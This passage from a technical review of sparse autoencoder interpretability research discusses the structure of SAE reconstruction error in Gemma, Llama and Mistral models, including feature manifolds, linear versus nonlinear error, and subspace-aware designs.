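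Curvature could produce a similar constant without any noise. If activations lie on a curved surface, a few latents can only approximate it with flat pieces, and the approximation error grows with the curvature. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The geometry of a layer's activations was a better predictor than depth alone of how quickly the error fell as SAE width increased. On 150 artificial surfaces, intrinsic dimension determined how quickly the error fell, and curvature determined how much remained at the largest width.

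There is less evidence about the constant itself, because most layers have SAEs of only two widths in common, which is not enough to estimate it. At the six layers with more widths, the fitted constants followed the order that Zaher and colleagues predicted from geometry, but six layers are too few to rule out other explanations.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues examined the error vector itself, $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$, for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which left about 247,000 activations. They then fitted two linear predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest:

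$$e(x) \approx Bx, \qquad \lVert e(x)\rVert^2 \approx a^\top x$$

The matrix $B$ predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. The single direction $a$ predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance of the error vector's squared length. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but this shrinkage does not explain the first result. If $B$ had only corrected for shrinkage, its prediction would have pointed along $x$, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the actual similarity was around 0.5.

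Features that the SAE has not learned would explain both results. Suppose an SAE lacks two features with perpendicular directions $y_1$ and $y_2$, which have strengths 3 and 4 whenever they are active. Projecting the activation onto their plane recovers the missing vector exactly. The dot product of the activation with $a = 3y_1 + 4y_2$ gives the missing vector's squared length, which is 9 if only the first feature is active, 16 if only the second is, and 25 if both are.

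If the missing component $z$ is instead Gaussian with mean zero, no linear function of $z$ correlates with $\lVert z\rVert^2$, because $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely and have the same length. With 24 coordinates, the standard deviation of the squared length is about 29% of its mean, and a linear prediction would miss all of that variation. With 2,000 coordinates it is only about 3%, which would hardly affect the score. The high scores for length are therefore evidence against a large low-rank Gaussian component in the error, but they are compatible with noise in many directions.

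Small and large dictionaries also mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. In Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by one constant predicted a larger SAE's squared error well.

Dropping the first 200 tokens excludes the best-known massive activations, which could have dominated the regressions. The results describe ordinary text better as a result, but they don't show how SAEs handle the start of a text. The data could still include extreme activations on later full stops or newlines.

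### The part that width does not reduce

Engels and colleagues call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder, $e(x) - Bx$, the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew wider at a fixed L0, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant even when width increased more than tenfold. The nonlinear error fell when more latents were active. At other layers, it also fell somewhat with width, although fewer SAEs were available there.

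To explain this, they divide the error into three sources:

$$e(x) = \text{unlearned features} + \text{dense term} + \text{introduced error}$$

Introduced error arises when the SAE gets the strengths or directions of its own features slightly wrong. A wider dictionary learns more features, which reduces only the error from unlearned features. They suggest that the linear error is mostly unlearned features and the dense term, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. On this account, the dense term is separate from the flat part of the error. It is the gap between that flat part and the level where the total error would settle in an infinitely wide SAE.

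They tested the method by treating an SAE's reconstructions as data, so that the true features were known, and adding Gaussian noise. The estimated dense term correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the data, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the SAE's output. But when they built the data from 100,000 random directions instead, the nonlinear estimate changed with the number of missing features even without noise. The method therefore depends on real features being arranged like the SAE's own directions.

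The nonlinear error can also contain part of a low-rank component, if the SAE rebuilds that component incompletely. Take a Gaussian coordinate $z$ with variance 1 that the SAE reproduces when it is large and drops when it is small. The error $e$ equals $z$ on the tokens where the SAE drops it and zero elsewhere, so

$$\mathbb{E}[e^2] = \mathbb{E}[e z] = m$$

where $m$ is the share of the variance that is missing. The best linear prediction of $e$ is $mz$, which has variance $m^2$, so it explains a fraction $m$ of the error. In the earlier example where an SAE kept 8 of 24 coordinates, it lost about 20% of the variance. A linear map could predict only 20% of that loss, and the other 80% would count as nonlinear error. It would depend mainly on how many latents are active and much less on the width of the dictionary, which matches what Engels and colleagues observed. Any content that competes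 for a limited number of active latents could produce the same pattern, however, so this is not specific evidence for a dense component.

The shared encoder is probably not the source of the nonlinear error. In another experiment, they kept the dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search for good latent strengths on each input. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The remaining possible sources are the dictionary and the limit on active latents.

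They also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE, where the two parts were about equally large. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences support the distinction between the two parts, but they are modest. Even the linear part was hard to describe sparsely, although it was thought to contain many unlearned features.

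### Is the rank-24 component in the error?

Restoring either part of the error improved Gemma 2 9B's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. Engels and colleagues thus found nothing in the error with an outsized effect on the model. The component that Deng and colleagues studied in Gemma 2 2B does have an outsized effect, since even removing the nearly identical principal components raised the loss 2.8-fold.

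According to Neuronpedia, replacing the activations with reconstructions from the Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer raises the loss by only about 4%. The loss should rise far more if the SAE failed to reconstruct the leading components. This holds even if removing those components does harm mainly by producing unusual values, because the SAE would then at least have to keep those values normal.

So the reconstruction probably contains most of this component. The number of dense latents dropped when Deng and colleagues added a dense path, which is consistent with this, because an SAE that had left out the component would have had no latents for the path to replace. The remaining error may still include some of the component's smaller coordinates.

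Engels and colleagues suggest adding low-rank dense side channels to SAEs, because the error's predictability may mean that some subspaces are hard for SAEs to learn. But they report how accurately $B$ predicts the error, not how many directions it needs. The predicted errors would span nearly the whole space if $B$ recovers thousands of rare, unlearned features, but only a few directions if it recovers a low-rank component. Their singular values would distinguish these cases.

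### Features that are sparse but multi-dimensional

A sparse feature can also be hard for an SAE to reconstruct. Some features take values along a curve or surface, called a feature manifold. For example, several models represent the days of the week as a ring. The ring needs at least two dimensions, but the feature is active on only the few tokens where the day matters.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked how an SAE would divide its latents among such features. Let feature $i$ be active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the loss on it when it gets $n_i$ latents. The SAE then minimises

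$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

A one-dimensional feature that is either on or off needs one latent, and more do not help. When a feature lies on a manifold, extra latents can keep lowering the loss because each covers a smaller piece of the manifold, a pattern called tiling. The SAE may then use latents for a common manifold instead of for rare features.

If frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$, the problem arises when $\beta < \alpha$. In one simulation, the most frequent feature was a manifold and all others were on-or-off features. An SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features and used the other 97% of its latents on the manifold. A single sparse manifold could therefore leave many other features in the reconstruction error.

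It is unclear whether this happens in practice. SAEs trained on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, could use at least 10,000 latents in the higher-dimensional cases. When the distance varied, which Michaud and colleagues consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably one for the positive direction and one for the negative. In that case, a manifold produces pairs of latents pointing in opposite directions, and they fire rarely because the feature itself is rare.

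Michaud and colleagues' estimate of $\alpha$ does not settle the matter. They measured how latent firing rates decline with rank in two Gemma Scope SAEs, found exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the exponent as $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs outside the model. They also looked for tightly packed latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Only 10 to 100 latents in some SAEs had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the SAE they inspected those neighbours were all dead. This is evidence against heavy tiling of low-dimensional manifolds, though they leave the question open.

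### Rebuilt, but in fragments

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examine how SAEs represent known manifolds, including days, years, colours and temperatures. They distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold. In shattering, separate latents cover separate regions of it. In dilution, many overlapping latents jointly represent the manifold, and no small group of them is enough to represent it.

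In a synthetic test with 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, SAEs came closest to capturing the manifolds with about four active latents, shattering them with fewer and diluting them with more. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active latents. They selected latents one by one to reconstruct each manifold, and the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. For years, for instance, many latents responded to the last digit, so they fired once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

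The SAEs spread the dense component rather than omit it, partly because they analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. That threshold is less demanding than it sounds if the activations included first tokens, because Delisle and Tan found that PC1 alone held 97% of the variance in the middle layer of this model. An SAE could then pass while reconstructing little besides PC1.

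Their method for finding groups of latents can also miss dense components. It models which latents fire together, with one parameter for each latent's overall firing rate and one for each pair's interaction. The rate parameters account for latents that fire on nearly everything, so these latents show only weak interactions. This helps when searching for weekdays or colours, but the method could miss a group of dense latents that spans one subspace.

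### Latents with several dimensions

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) give each dictionary unit a subspace instead of a single direction. The SAE selects a few units per token, and each selected unit contributes several signed coordinates.

They motivate the design with a lower bound. Suppose a feature fills part of a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions, and an SAE may use at most $k < d$ latents for it at once. To keep every error below $\varepsilon$, the number of latents it needs is at least

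$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a feature in a plane and one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. With $k \ge d$, $d$ latents suffice. The bound involves dimension but not frequency, so it applies to a dense component just as well. For 24 dimensions and 8 active latents the exponent is 2, and halving the error quadruples the bound.

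An L1 penalty also encourages feature splitting, even when a basis can reconstruct the features. For a point at (1, 1), the latent activations sum to 2 with latents along the two axes, but only 1.41 with one latent along the diagonal. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such a direction can lower the regularised loss, though their proof does not cover TopK.

In layer 8 of Mistral-7B, the 12 dominant latents of an ordinary SAE supplied 28% of the activation among the 77 latents that respond to month names. In the subspace design, two of eight groups supplied 67%. Part of that difference comes from the number of units, since 12 of 77 is 16% and two of eight is 25%. However, one group contained the complete ring of months in calendar order.

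On GPT-2, with matched budgets, the subspace design showed less feature absorption and predicted the members of a concept family more accurately from a few coordinates, but its reconstructions were worse. These results suggest that subspaces mainly help with content that an SAE already reconstructs in pieces. If content went missing mainly because latents are one-dimensional, subspaces should have reduced the error.

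### Telling one dense subspace from many sparse ones

Multi-dimensional features with overlapping subspaces can look like one dense component, like the earlier 1,000 sparse features that share a direction. Suppose 240 features occupy different planes inside the same 24 dimensions, and each is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. At least one is active on 91% of tokens, and together they can give all 24 directions similar variance. Principal component analysis would then find a 24-dimensional component that is almost always active. But an average token has only 2.4 active features, so its position in the subspace can be described with about five numbers and a record of which planes are in use.

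Counting how many numbers are needed to describe the component at each token would therefore distinguish the two accounts. One could project activations onto the rank-24 component and train a subspace-aware SAE on those 24 coordinates alone. If the component consisted of the 240 planes, a few active groups would reconstruct nearly all of it. If it consisted of 24 independent Gaussian coordinates, keeping the five largest at each token would retain only about two-thirds of the variance. A learned dictionary could do somewhat better even on Gaussian data, so one should also train the same SAE on Gaussian samples with the same covariance. If the SAE reconstructed the real coordinates no better than the Gaussian ones, that would support a shared dense subspace.

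The groups' firing rates would also help distinguish a dense component from sparse manifolds. A dense component should appear as one or a few groups active on nearly every token, while sparse manifolds should appear as many groups that are rarely active. The test loses its power when many features are active at once, because a dozen active planes would fill all 24 dimensions.

None of these studies appears to have made this comparison. Dalili and Mahdavi have a suitable architecture but use it to study concepts such as months. Their model of activations also assumes that only a few features are active at a time. Deng and colleagues isolated a suitable subspace, but their linear path cannot show whether the subspace's coordinates have their own sparse description.
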